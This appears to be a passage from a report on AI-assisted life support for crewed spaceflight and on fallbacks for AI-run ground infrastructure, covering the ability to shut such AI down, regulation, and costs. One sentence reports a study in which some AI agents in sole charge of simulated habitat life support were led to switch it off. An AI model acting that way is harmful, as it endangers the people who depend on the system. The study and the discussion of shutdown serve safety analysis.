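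At the station's rate, the crew of a Mars mission lasting about three years should expect about five urgent incidents. If incidents occurred independently, the chance of having none would be e^(−1.7 × 3), or about 0.6%. A smaller ship might have fewer faults, but its crew would get no deliveries on the way. Vera adds that a few weeks after departure, the crew would already need a year to get home.

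How much the delay matters depends on the fault. If the scrubber fails in a capsule the size of Orion, four people have about three hours before carbon dioxide reaches 2%. At the longest delay, that is enough time for four exchanges with Earth if both sides reply immediately. In the 100-cubic-metre habitat, they would have time for about 24. A leak that lowers the pressure by 10 mmHg a minute leaves 33 minutes, too short for one exchange. Contact with Earth may also be impossible for days or weeks at a time, according to Texas A&M Engineering.

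NASA has used a mock deep-space habitat to test how communication delays affect crews and flight controllers. The two groups worked through routine tasks, equipment failures and medical emergencies with delays of up to 300 seconds. Frank reports that longer delays generally increased mental workload for both groups, while planning and fault-finding software reduced it. The longest delay tested was well short of the maximum for Mars, so the effect on a Mars mission could be larger.

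The limits of written procedures are a better reason to use AI than communication delay. Vera describes the station's response procedures as "one failure deep", which means that when a second fault follows the first, the crew relies on the judgement of flight controllers. A Mars crew would have to supply that judgement itself, with whatever help its software could give. Delay alone is not a reason to use AI, because printed procedures and stored chemicals also work without contact with Earth.

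### NASA's vehicle system manager

NASA's vehicle system manager is software for running a habitat while its crew is away. The agency expected the Gateway space station to be empty for most of the year and required it to run for up to 21 days without contact with Earth. In a demonstration published in 2018, the software operated a simulated habitat through a 55-minute eclipse, when a solar-powered craft has to run on stored energy.

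The simulation covered the habitat's computers, its power system and the part of life support that handles air. Thirteen pieces of equipment, some real and some simulated, drew power. A planning program first scheduled them over the next two hours. If pᵢ is the power that item i draws and xᵢ(t) is 1 when the item is on and 0 when it is off, then the schedule had to satisfy

Σ pᵢxᵢ(t) ≤ P_max at every moment, and Σ pᵢTᵢ ≤ E over the two hours

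where P_max is the most power the habitat can supply at once, Tᵢ the time for which item i runs and E the total energy available. Other rules made some items switch on and off together, or limited how long an item could stay off. An item with a 30-minute limit, for example, had to run at some point during the eclipse, however scarce the power was.

A second program carried out the plan, which had 312 steps, by sending commands to the equipment and checking the results. A third looked for faults by comparing 208 readings with models of how the equipment should behave. When the two no longer matched, it searched for faults that would explain the difference. It could detect and respond to 159 faults. The planner ran again every five minutes, or as soon as a fault appeared, to produce a schedule that the remaining equipment could follow.

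NASA tested the software in eight scenarios, some normal and some with faults. Frank concludes that it could operate the habitat by itself, but does not give a rate of missed faults or false alarms. Most of the software relied on explicit models and rules that engineers wrote, which makes its behaviour easier to check than a language model's but limits it to faults that someone has anticipated.

The simulated habitat had no crew, which made the task easier. Nobody was producing carbon dioxide, so the air equipment could stop for a while without hurting anyone, and nobody could unplug the wrong cable, as Lazutkin did on Mir. The demonstration is therefore good evidence that software can manage power and equipment in an empty habitat, but weak evidence that it could keep a crew alive.

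NASA later expanded the simulation to 24 items and about 50 operating rules. By 2019 it had put a related fault-finding system for Orion, with a model of about 5,000 faults, on the kind of computer used in spacecraft. An earlier version had processed data from Orion's first test flight. The system traces what each fault would cut off and identifies any function that one more failure would stop. On Orion, it would mainly help the crew understand what had happened, so the work shifted towards advice as it got closer to a crewed spacecraft.

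Manikkan and colleagues at Purdue University built a model that uses temperature readings to estimate where and when an impact has damaged a habitat's insulation. It also estimates, with a range of uncertainty, how long the crew has before the temperature becomes dangerous. The model worked on a laboratory habitat, but with the temperature control switched off, which made the damage easier to detect. *HabSim* (Vaccino, Lund and colleagues, 2025) simulates a fire in a lunar habitat from its first spread to its detection and suppression. Researchers can use it to study many versions of an accident that they could not safely stage with people inside.

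### People with and without an assistant

Daphne-AT is an AI assistant for life-support faults, developed at Texas A&M University. It receives the habitat's sensor readings and alerts the crew when one leaves its normal range. It then compares the pattern of readings with a database of known faults and offers the matching procedure. High carbon dioxide, low oxygen and high humidity together, for instance, might indicate a failed scrubber.

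In the first laboratory test, 12 people with scientific or technical backgrounds each tried to fix five simulated faults with the assistant and five without it. They followed the procedures in a virtual copy of a NASA habitat. Josan, Dutta and colleagues (2022), in *Results from First Laboratory Testing of Virtual Assistant Daphne-AT*, report these averages:

| Measure | With Daphne-AT | Without |
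|---|---|---|
| Faults resolved, out of five | 4.1 | 2.7 |
| Mental workload, out of 100 | 46 | 66 |
| Awareness of the situation, by questionnaire | 5.2 | 4.4 |

The first two differences are unlikely to be due to chance, but the third is borderline. Texas A&M Engineering reports that participants also worked faster with the assistant.

The team then moved to the real habitat, the Human Exploration Research Analog (HERA) at NASA's Johnson Space Center, where eight crews of four, including engineers, pilots and nurses, spent 45 days each. *Virtual Assistant for Anomaly Resolution in Long Duration Exploration Missions* (Selva, Josan and colleagues, 2022) describes the design used with the first crew. Each person handled six faults individually, three with the assistant and three without, and then the crew handled six harder ones together, again three with the assistant and three without. Early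 results were encouraging, but over the whole study the assistant did not significantly change how quickly people resolved faults.

Daniel Selva, who led the project, offered several explanations in This Week in Space's *More AI in Space* (2025). The HERA crews were more experienced and had weeks to learn the equipment, while the laboratory sessions lasted about two hours. When working without Daphne-AT, the HERA crews also had a one-page emergency chart, modelled on those on the station, which listed each fault's signs beside its remedy, while people in the laboratory had to look through a manual of about ten pages. Selva suspects that a chart is good enough, and perhaps faster, for simple or familiar faults, and that an assistant would help more with complicated or unknown ones.

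That is plausible, but the HERA result does not prove it. It does show how much an assistant's apparent value depends on what people would otherwise use. A printed chart costs almost nothing and needs no power, so it is a fairer comparison than a long manual. Crews on a Mars mission would also have delayed advice from Earth. The Austrian Space Forum's *AMADEE-24 Science Series* (2024) describes an experiment closer to that situation, in which people on a simulated Mars mission maintained life-support equipment with no help, with a chatbot, with human advisers on a ten-minute delay, or with both.

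In the HERA trial, speech recognition worked much worse inside the habitat, probably because of echoes, and the team dropped it. Dutta, Josan and colleagues (2022) explain in *Virtual Assistants for Anomaly Treatment* that crews needed to talk to the assistant while their hands were busy with hardware. A more serious weakness was that this version of the assistant, Daphne-AT, could not use anything the crew told it. If the readings fitted both a clogged filter and a broken sensor, the crew could look at the filter, but Daphne-AT could not take the result into account. An inspection of that kind had found the wet connector on the space station in 2007. The team has since worked on a version that asks the crew to make such checks.

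Daphne-AT now uses a large language model to answer questions, with a database of equipment and procedures to limit false answers. Vatavu and others tested another language model, Harmony, with seven people on simulated missions, but measured what it was like to use rather than how well people handled faults.

### When the assistant is missing or wrong

In the laboratory and HERA trials, Daphne-AT almost always gave the right answer. They therefore reveal little about what happens when it is wrong. The chance that a crew fixes a fault with an assistant's help is

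S = a × r + (1 − a) × w

where a is the chance that the advice is right, r the chance that the crew succeeds with right advice, and w the chance that it succeeds despite wrong advice. The laboratory results put r at about 82%, and people succeeded 54% of the time unaided. If they had followed wrong advice every time and failed, the assistant would have had to be right about 66% of the time just to match that. For a trained crew that could fix 80% of faults unaided, it would have to be right about 98% of the time.

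The outcome therefore depends heavily on w, which reflects whether people notice bad advice and recover from it. In later studies, Selva's team deliberately varied the assistant's accuracy and saw trust rise and fall with it. That is mildly reassuring, but people can adjust their trust after several mistakes and still follow the first one, which in a life-support emergency may be the one that does the harm. Frank found that astronauts on the station trusted the software's recommendations a great deal and were likely to follow them, even though an error in its models would mislead them.

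Selva recalled that the pilots in HERA tended to be more reluctant to use the assistant, and that at least one, who was also the mission commander, felt responsible and wanted to keep control.

The trials also provide little evidence about what happens when people lose an assistant they have come to depend on. Working without Daphne-AT for one session is different from losing it after two years of letting it diagnose every fault. Older research suggests that the effect depends on the degree of automation. In *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch compared three aids for people supervising an automatic system. All three improved performance and reduced workload, but people who had used the most automated one had trouble when they returned to manual control.

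Crews could practise manual control in flight. In a simulator first made for the European Space Agency, people supervise the oxygen, pressure, carbon dioxide and temperature in a space capsule, and take over by hand whenever the automatic control of one of them fails. *Design of an Adaptive Human-Machine System Based on Dynamical Pattern Recognition* notes that the manual tasks can be difficult, which is a good reason to rehearse them. Regular drills without the assistant would also show crews how much they had come to rely on it.

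### How much control to hand over

A December 2025 survey in *Space AI* (Wang, 2025) includes decision support among AI's uses in deep space, and life support among its uses in future settlements. Wang argues that delays and time pressure make both purely manual control and rigid pre-programmed behaviour inadequate. But the survey lists unsolved problems, including how to verify an AI's decisions and how to keep it working under radiation with limited power. For now, those problems favour a modest role in life support, in which AI diagnoses and recommends while simpler, well-tested controls keep the equipment within fixed limits.

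One argument for fuller autonomy is that a crew of four cannot do the work of a control centre and also has to sleep. Vera proposes that onboard systems should automate as much as they safely can, with the crew acting as extra sensors and flexible problem solvers, and non-urgent work handled on Earth. An AI that must wait for approval could also act too late.

This argument is persuasive for empty habitats and for routine work such as scheduling power, but weaker for emergencies in occupied habitats. Many of the fastest responses, such as closing a valve when the pressure drops, need only a simple automatic rule. AI is more useful when several things go wrong in a way nobody foresaw, but engineers can't test it thoroughly on such cases, and the crew would find its advice hardest to check. Most scrubber failures also leave people time to question a diagnosis before acting on it.

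Opinions differ on how soon this balance will change. Selva said in August 2025 that language models had almost solved the problem of communicating with machines, but that reasoning and planning needed another generation of AI. In July 2026, Tremper still judged AI not intelligent enough to keep travellers safe (*AI is not ready to fly solo in space*, 2026). Models are improving quickly, and a current one might well diagnose an unfamiliar fault better than Daphne-AT could. Sole control also requires years of reliable behaviour, which is harder to establish. Habdank (2026), in *Can agents whose sole duty is to keep humans alive be hijacked*, tested AI agents that had sole charge of life support in a simulated lunar habitat, and found that some models could be led to switch it off, while others mostly refused.

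A manual fallback for an AI in sole control would therefore have to cover harmful commands as well as breakdowns. NASA's override rule would help only if the override worked without the AI. Stored chemicals would give the crew time to decide whether to trust the controller again. The crew would also need a carbon dioxide gauge independent of the AI, or they might not know anything was wrong.

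## AI-run systems on the ground that people cannot run by hand

On the ground, AI already directly controls some equipment that people depend on, including cooling plants and driverless cars. Google designed the AI that cools its data centres so that ordinary automation or human operators could take over at any time. Waymo's driverless cars relied on remote staff for help, and hundreds stalled in San Francisco in December 2025 when too many needed help at once. After the 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, which involved no AI, staff had to take back control of a large system from computers they could no longer trust.

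### Google's data-centre cooling

Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, which chillers, pumps and fans must remove. In 2016 Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended settings for this equipment, and operators entered them by hand. The operators found this too much work and asked whether the AI could apply the settings itself. By 2018 it could, as *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes.

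Every five minutes, the cloud-based AI takes readings from thousands of sensors. Neural networks predict how different combinations of settings would affect energy use. The AI discards combinations whose predicted effects are too uncertain and selects the one that should use the least energy within safety limits set by the operators. It sends the instructions to the data centre, where a local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

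Operators can leave AI control at any time, which returns the cooling plant to the fixed rules that the industry normally uses to automate cooling. Their commands also override the AI's. If the AI breaks a safety limit, the system switches to a neutral state without waiting for an operator. The handover is smooth, so the machinery doesn't suddenly change speed.

This works because Google kept the existing control system and added the AI on top of it. The pumps and fans can keep running while the AI is off. If they stopped, there would be little time to respond. One megawatt of servers would warm 5,000 cubic metres of air by about 10 °C a minute if nothing else absorbed the heat. In practice, the building and equipment absorb much of the heat, and servers can shut down before they overheat. A shutdown interrupts the service but normally leaves the building safe.

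The safeguards reduced the possible savings because Google kept the AI to a narrower range of settings than it could have used. Even so, cooling was 12% more efficient than before when the system launched and about 30% more efficient nine months later.

Those savings could eventually undermine the fallback. If the AI needs 70 units of energy for a job that used to take 100, returning to the old rules raises consumption by 43%. A data centre can handle that increase only if it has kept enough spare power and cooling capacity. If the owner has used the savings to install more servers, the old rules might no longer cope with the load.

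It is harder to tell how the arrangement has worked since 2018. Gamble and Gao expected to widen the AI's limits as the technology matured. Data Centre Magazine (2026) reports that Google has used DeepMind's neural networks across its worldwide fleet and cut cooling energy by 40%. But it dates this from 2016, when the AI only advised operators, so it is unclear how many sites give the AI direct control. The energy figure also doesn't measure how often operators have had to take over, or how well the old rules worked when they did. Google's design is therefore a good model for a fallback, but it is weak evidence of how one performs in a real failure.

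### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out across the city. More than 1,500 of Waymo's driverless taxis stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the county transportation authority (SFCTA)'s account of a city hearing the following March.

According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, and they crossed more than 7,000 that day. But the cars sometimes sent requests for remote staff to confirm that a choice was safe. So many did this at once that a backlog built up, replies came late and the waiting cars added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and says they had worked well in smaller power cuts.

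Remote help was a fallback that the whole fleet shared. A simple model shows how quickly it can become overloaded. Suppose there are N cars, each of which drives for D minutes between requests, and the staff can answer C requests a minute. There is little waiting as long as N ÷ D stays below C. Above that, the average wait settles at about

W = N ÷ C − D

A hypothetical fleet has 1,000 cars and staff who can answer 20 requests a minute. These numbers are invented because Waymo declined to say at the hearing how many remote operators it had.

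| Situation | Time between requests | Answers per minute | Average wait | Share of cars waiting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | 2 hours | 20 | Almost none | Almost none |
| Power cut | 15 minutes | 20 | 35 minutes | 70% |
| Power cut, twice the staff | 15 minutes | 40 | 10 minutes | 40% |
| Power cut, half as many requests | 30 minutes | 20 | 20 minutes | 40% |

On an ordinary day, the staff have more than twice the capacity they need, yet a power cut still stops most of the fleet. By this measure, reducing requests helps as much as hiring more people. Waymo chose mainly to reduce requests, by giving its cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights were out. It also told the hearing that it had given its hotline staff more training and introduced a way to deal with the most urgent problems first.

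During the power cut, Waymo suspended its service, directed the cars to pull over and brought them back to its depots in waves. In at least 63 cases, someone had to go and retrieve a car. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one at the substation.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" rather than a fault in the cars' software. That is fair in that the cars stopped and asked for help as designed. But the designers also assumed that someone would answer promptly, and Waymo could have tested that assumption against a city-wide power cut. Freeing the cars was also difficult. A commentary from Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff who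 dealt with each car separately might struggle to clear them in the right order.

Stopping was close to a safe state for a single car, but hundreds of stopped cars could endanger people elsewhere, so the fleet had nothing close to a safe state.

Waymo's changes should help in another power cut, but an earthquake could also damage roads and the mobile networks that remote staff rely on. Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now require some proof that the cars would handle an earthquake properly.

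### Ukraine's power grid

On 23 December 2015, attackers broke into the control systems of three regional electricity companies in Ukraine within half an hour. They used stolen staff logins and remote-control software to open circuit breakers, cutting off about 225,000 customers. This account comes from *Cyber-Attack Against Ukrainian Critical Infrastructure*, an alert by the American cybersecurity agency CISA based on interviews with the companies' staff. The US government later attributed the attack to the Russian state.

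CyOTE (2025), an American programme that studies attacks on industrial equipment, counts more than 50 substations and a power cut of several hours. SANS, a security training institute, and E-ISAC, the electricity industry's information-sharing centre, cite an early report of 30 substations disconnected for three hours, made before it was clear that the attackers had hit three companies.

The attackers also tried to slow the recovery. They wiped control computers, disabled the devices that linked substations to the network, and scheduled the servers' backup power supplies to disconnect. Staff therefore restored power manually, by working the breakers at the substations. All three companies were still operating under constraints when CISA reported on the attack.

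The manual fallback worked because the breakers did not need the control network, the staff knew how to use them, and they had time to do so. A few hours without electricity in December is unpleasant, and dangerous for some people, but most can get through it. A crew in a small capsule with a failed scrubber could not wait that long.

Closing a breaker is also fairly simple, and the breaker then stays closed. These companies distributed electricity locally and did not have to match supply and demand across the whole country from minute to minute. The Ukrainian case is therefore strong evidence for keeping switches that people can reach, but much weaker evidence that people could run an entire modern grid by hand.

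CISA advised companies to plan for a control system that is actively working against safe operation. This is harder to deal with than a breakdown because a system under hostile control can give harmful commands and prevent staff from undoing them. The same advice applies to an AI that its operators no longer trust, whether because of an attacker, a fault or the AI's own behaviour.

| Case | What took over | What limited it |
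|---|---|---|
| Google's cooling | Ordinary automation or operators | Spare capacity for less efficient cooling |
| San Francisco's driverless cars | Remote staff, then people sent to the cars | How many requests the staff could answer |
| Ukraine's grid | Staff working breakers by hand | How quickly they could reach the substations |

### Can people switch it off?

If an AI is faulty or its operators no longer trust it, the obvious response is to switch it off. That is harder when people depend on what it runs. The argument for keeping a fallback can be set out in four steps:

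1. Switching off a faulty or untrusted AI is a safety measure.
2. It is safe only if something else can hold the system within the time to effect.
3. Without a fallback, nothing else can.
4. So, without a fallback, the measure is unavailable when people need it.

The second step needs an exception for systems with a safe state. If a data centre handles nothing urgent, its owner can switch off both the AI and the servers. The San Francisco case is a reason to apply this exception cautiously, since a stop that is safe for one machine may not be safe for many.

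The conclusion is also slightly too strong. People can usually still switch the AI off and accept the consequences, and sometimes they should. Suppose that leaving the AI on has a probability p of causing harm H, while switching it off causes harm S for certain. Switching it off is the better choice when

p > S ÷ H

If a disaster would cause 1,000 units of harm (H) and an unprepared shutdown would cause 200, people should switch the AI off only when they think the chance of disaster is above 20%. If a good fallback reduces the harm of a shutdown to 2, a chance above 0.2% is enough.

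A manual fallback lets people shut down an AI on a slight suspicion and investigate afterwards. Without one, they have good reason to wait for stronger evidence, which may arrive too late, and to shut the AI down only as a last resort. Anyone who gained control of the AI would also have power over the people who depended on it.

### Systems that nobody could ever run by hand

One objection is that people already rely on machines they could never control by hand. Some fighter aircraft are deliberately unstable, which makes them more agile. Their fly-by-wire controls send the pilot's inputs to computers, which adjust the control surfaces many times a second to keep the aircraft steady. If a small error in the aircraft's angle doubled every quarter of a second, it would grow sixteenfold in one second, about the time a pilot might need to notice and respond. Air forces have used such aircraft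 for decades, even though no pilot could fly one with the computers off.

This is a good reply to the view that people must be able to run every vital system by hand. But the argument for fallbacks only requires that something can take over, whether or not it is a person. Designers of such aircraft usually provide several flight computers, sometimes with a simpler backup mode. The pilot can also eject, but a town that relies on an AI-run water supply has no similar way out.

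The computers that steady an aircraft do a narrow job. Engineers can describe it with equations and test it across the aircraft's full range of speeds and altitudes, so pilots have little reason to want the software off. An AI that has learned a broader job from data may fail in situations that neither its training nor its tests covered, so being able to switch it off matters more than it does for flight software.

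Much therefore depends on how far engineers can trust their tests. If they could show that an AI was as predictable as a flight control program, it would be reasonable to accept it in some systems without a full replacement. NASA's rules on software common-mode failure allow this if the programme can justify the risk. The risk would currently be hard to justify for an AI with a broad task.

### A simple controller instead of a person

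Another objection is that a simple automatic controller may be a better fallback than a human. People are slow, need sleep and lose skills they don't practise, whereas a thermostat responds immediately at any hour. Google's cooling falls back on ordinary automation, so operators don't have to run the machinery by hand.

Cybersecurity agencies in seven countries, led by CISA in the United States and ASD's ACSC in Australia, accept this approach in *Principles for the secure integration of artificial intelligence in operational technology*. Operational technology means the computers that control physical equipment such as pumps, valves and power lines. The agencies recommend a failsafe that returns any AI-run process to traditional automation or manual control, and thresholds for safety and performance below which the plant stops using AI.

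A scrubber is well suited to a simple controller, which could start it when carbon dioxide reached 0.5% and stop it at 0.3%. With four people in 100 cubic metres of air, the level would take a little over two hours to rise from 0.3% to 0.5%, so the scrubber would switch on several times a day. An AI might save electricity by running it when power was plentiful, but the crew could manage without that saving.

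The objection is largely right when the job is to keep a few measurements within limits, but it is less convincing for driving. A rule as simple as a thermostat's cannot take a car through a crowded junction, and the simplest fallback, stopping, blocked San Francisco's streets. In Ukraine, the attackers might also have been able to reach an automatic backup on the same network. People are more useful when the situation requires judgement or when every computer is suspect.

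A simple controller helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the AI. It needs its own processor and power supply, and at least one sensor whose readings the AI can't alter. It also needs a direct connection to the valves and motors, so that its commands still get through if the main network is down. The AI must not be able to change the controller's settings or switch it off. Staff should update the two systems through separate accounts, because the attackers in Ukraine used genuine logins.

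The changeover switch needs the same care because both controllers depend on it. It should transfer control to the simple controller when the AI's signal stops, and people should be able to operate it by hand. In 2007, a short circuit in one power-off line disabled three computers at once on the space station, and a shared switch could create the same weakness.

A backup must also be able to carry the full load. Operators can check this only by switching the AI off for a while under demanding conditions, preferably when people are ready to step in. If the backup takes over too readily, it will sometimes override an AI that was right, so the thresholds for takeover also need testing.

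Google's design meets some of these conditions. The local controller is in the data centre and checks the AI's instructions against its own limits, so a fault in the cloud should not push the plant outside those limits. But Gamble and Gao do not say whether the local controller has separate sensors. If both systems relied on the same sensor and it read too low, both might provide too little cooling.

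Simple controllers may also become more complex. The joint guidance lists small trained models that some local controllers already run for jobs such as balancing loads and "maintaining a known safe state". These models may work well, but a backup that relies on one is less clearly different from the AI system it is meant to replace. If the backup's model and the main system's model came from the same supplier or learned from the same data, they might make the same mistake.

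### What the rules require

The European Union's AI Act puts its strictest duties on AI that it classes as high-risk. *Article 14*, as published by the European Commission, requires that the people overseeing such a system be able, as far as is appropriate and proportionate, to override its output and to halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or similar procedure.

The Act's wording refers to the AI system halting, and an AI can stop cleanly yet leave the pumps it was controlling without instructions. A regulator might well interpret "safe state" to include the pumps, but the article is not explicit about this and does not require anything to take over from the AI.

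*Article 15*, also published by the European Commission, comes closer. It requires high-risk AI to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, which providers *may* achieve through redundancy, and that *may* include backup or fail-safe plans. *Recital 75*, part of the Act's preamble and published by Mishcon de Reya, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting the AI's operation. For a water supply, a regulator could reasonably argue that "as resilient as possible" means having a backup that keeps the water flowing, but the provider could reply that the Act makes this optional.

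Many AI systems in infrastructure will not count as high-risk under the EU AI Act. According to ai-act-law.eu's *Recital 55 Classification of high-risk AI systems in critical infrastructure*, the category covers AI used as a safety component in running road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or supplies of water, gas, heating and electricity. In July 2026 the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* narrowed the definition of a safety component. The definition now excludes AI used only for non-safety purposes such as efficiency, convenience or automation, unless a failure would endanger health and safety. The law firm McCann FitzGerald, in *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, describes the Commission's draft guidelines as a "narrow gateway" to high-risk status.

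The European Commission gives the example of an AI that controls fire alarms in a cloud computing centre, which is high-risk under this test. An AI with sole control of a town's water would probably be high-risk too, but a cooling system like Google's probably would not, as long as the old control rules could take over and a failure put nobody in danger. This is sensible, because the duties fall mainly where people have no other protection. But a company could convince itself that its fallback was good enough without ever testing it. Driverless cars come mainly under separate EU vehicle rules.

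The July regulation did not change the wording of Articles 14 and 15 but postponed them. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk AI in infrastructure, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that EU safety law already covers. The EU's reasons included delays in preparing technical standards and in setting up national bodies to assess compliance.

If a company installs an AI before the relevant date, the duties apply only if it later changes the design significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether or not their design changes. A private water company could therefore install an AI in 2027 and run it for years without meeting either article, provided it made no significant changes to the design.

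The joint guidance of December 2025 deals more directly with what happens after an AI stops. Besides the failsafe, the agencies want operators' safety and emergency plans to include ways of bypassing or replacing the AI. They advise buyers to ask whether the equipment can work without the supplier's cloud, and to make sure the operator can disable its AI features. They also want staff to learn to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as voltage readings or their own senses.

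The agencies also recommend limiting AI's active control of equipment unless a person is involved, because problems can escalate before operators notice them. They think language models "almost certainly" should not make safety decisions in these settings. All of these recommendations are voluntary.

As first introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025) would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable it and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". It would also have required them to consider the disruption a shutdown might cause and to have a tested plan for continuing to operate without the AI. These requirements covered most of the shutdown argument, but the bill did not specify how independent the fallback had to be.

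Legislators removed those requirements before passing the bill, according to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy that takes account of a recognised framework. The operator writes the policy after the AI goes into service, and a plan prepared under federal rules is enough. The requirement covers only AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the law does not define.

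| Rule | Must people be able to switch the AI off? | Must something else be able to take over? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 15 | Yes, where appropriate | Not explicitly | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| Joint guidance, 2025 | Recommended | Recommended | Voluntary |
| Montana bill as introduced | Yes | Yes, with testing | Never became law |
| Montana law as enacted | No | No | In force since 2025 |

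The Montana law may also make it harder for the state or its cities to add such a requirement later. It allows them to restrict the private use of computing only when the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The original bill listed the ability to shut down AI-run infrastructure and return it to human control as one such interest, but the enacted law replaced this with the writing of a risk management policy. The list is not exhaustive, so a city could still argue that a working fallback qualifies, but it might have to do so in court.

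## What a manual fallback costs

Few rules require a working fallback, so the people who build or run a system usually decide whether one is worth having. They have to consider its mass, the space and working hours it takes up, and the accidents it might cause. The best figures come from spaceflight, where engineers account for every kilogram and nearly every hour.

### Mass

Lithium hydroxide is light enough for a week's emergency but very heavy for a trip to Mars. Jones, in *Design and Analysis of a Flexible, Reliable Deep Space Life Support System*, allows 1.75 kg per person per day, including the canister, so four people on a 1,000-day mission would need 7,000 kg. The space station's American scrubber, which can also support four people, has a mass of 201 kg. It also needs space, power and cooling, which Jones converts into an equivalent mass, bringing the total to about 540 kg. On that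 basis, the canisters are lighter only for missions of up to 77 days.

A fallback only has to last until the main system is repaired, though. By Jones's estimate, the scrubber would fail about once every 335 days, or three times in 1,000 days. If each repair took ten days, 210 kg of canisters would cover all three repairs.

That reserve helps only if the crew can repair the scrubber. Jones assumes that spare parts would fix nine failures in ten, since about a tenth of failures typically have a common cause that would also make the replacement fail. A single scrubber would then have about a 26% chance of failing beyond repair during the 1,000 days. If it did, the crew would need enough canisters for the rest of the journey, or another machine.

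| Carbon dioxide removal for four people, 1,000 days | Equivalent mass | Chance of losing it for good |
|---|---|---|
| One scrubber with spare parts | 800 kg | 26% |
| Two scrubbers of different designs, with parts | 1,600 kg | 4% |
| Four scrubbers of different designs, with parts | 3,200 kg | 0.03% |
| Lithium hydroxide throughout, with 10% extra canisters | 7,700 kg | Almost none |

The percentages follow from Jones's failure rates if the machines fail at random and share no faults. Those rates are rough because they come from a 1968 report. Someone would also have to develop and test all those designs for very few customers. An engineer at Northrop Grumman told O'Callaghan that only a limited number of companies can survive making smoke detectors for space.

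Jones prefers to recycle only the water and to store oxygen and lithium hydroxide for the full mission, warning that reliable recycling machines would be difficult, costly and slow to develop. Based on the figures for carbon dioxide alone, machines seem to be the better choice on a mission this long, but only if several truly different designs are available.

Repair adds mass, mostly in spare parts. Owens and de Weck (2018), in *International Space Station Operational Experience and its Impacts on Future Mission Supportability*, studied 50 replaceable units from the station's life support, weighing 1,377 kg in total. They calculate that to keep the chance of running short to 1 in 200 on a 1,200-day Mars mission, a crew would need 9,748 kg of spares, about seven times the mass of the equipment.

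The estimate would have been 14,335 kg without the station's operating experience. Half of the units were more reliable than engineers had predicted, but 18% were less reliable, and a pump in the urine processor failed nearly eight times as often as expected. Planners who relied on the predicted failure rates and aimed for a 1-in-200 chance of running short would actually have faced a chance of about 1 in 15.

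Stromgren, Goodliff and colleagues, in *The Threat of Uncertainty*, reach a similar result for a whole Mars habitat, including its power and communications. If engineers knew every failure rate exactly, 5,984 kg of spares would make the habitat 99% reliable over 1,100 days. With uncertain rates, they would need 12,000 to 17,000 kg to be 95% confident of the same reliability. Most of the problem comes from a few parts that fail much more often than expected, and nobody knows in advance which ones they will be.

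Only part of this is due to the manual fallback, since a ship would need most of the parts even if robots fitted them. The spares also strengthen the case for stored chemicals. Stromgren and colleagues point out that, beyond a certain mass of spares, it makes more sense to carry the supplies than the recycling machine. Making parts on board from a common stock of raw material could reduce the mass of spares, but only for parts that a crew can make to a good enough standard.

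### Crew time, training and access

Maintenance has taken astronauts more time than designers expected. Russell and Klaus (2007), in *Maintenance, reliability and policies for orbital space station life support systems*, compared design estimates with the hours crews recorded on Skylab, an American station of the 1970s, and on five early expeditions to the International Space Station. On the International Space Station, maintenance took as much as 60% longer than estimated. The designers had mostly left out work other than repairs, and the air equipment broke down more often than they expected.

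Russell and Klaus suggest allowing 3.0 to 3.3 hours a day for life-support maintenance with a crew of two or three. Over 1,000 days, that comes to at least 3,000 hours, or 375 eight-hour days. Much of this work would be necessary even without a manual fallback, and it gives the crew some practice with the equipment.

Repairs take crew time away from research. Vega, Kulikowski and colleagues (2024) point out in *Modeling Logistics and Supportability for Crewed Missions Beyond Low Earth Orbit* that a crew with too much to repair may not get to an urgent fault soon enough, and could lose the mission or their lives as a result. Waiting for advice from Earth would also lengthen repairs, though the crew could do other work in the meantime if the fault allowed it.

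Drills take much less time than maintenance. Stromgren, Escobar and colleagues found that station astronauts each spent an average of 1.6 hours a week on training of all kinds (*Predicting Crew Time Allocations for Lunar Orbital Missions*). For a 30-day visit to Gateway by four people, they estimate that 564 of the 2,880 crew hours would be free for research. A weekly one-hour drill for all four would take about 17 of those 564 hours, or 3%.

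Gateway crews are expected to do more of their training on the ground and less in flight. That makes sense for a month-long visit, but a crew returning from Mars might need a skill two years after last practising it on Earth.

Staffing a manual fallback can take more resources than training for it. On the ground, keeping one operator on standby for all 168 hours of the week takes more than four people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and sickness. In space, an extra person also needs life support. Based on Jones's figures, each person would need about 930 kg of recycling equipment and supplies over 1,000 days, plus 620 kg of dried food. The Soviet Project 705 submarines had crews of about 30, although their designers had hoped for 12.

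Equipment that people can repair by hand needs removable panels, connectors they can reach and room for their arms and tools. Jones counts each cubic metre of pressurised space on a Mars ship as 215.5 kg, so half a cubic metre of clear space in front of a scrubber adds about 108 kg by this measure, more than half the mass of the scrubber. Sealed equipment can be smaller and better protected from damp and dust, but the crew may be unable to fix it.

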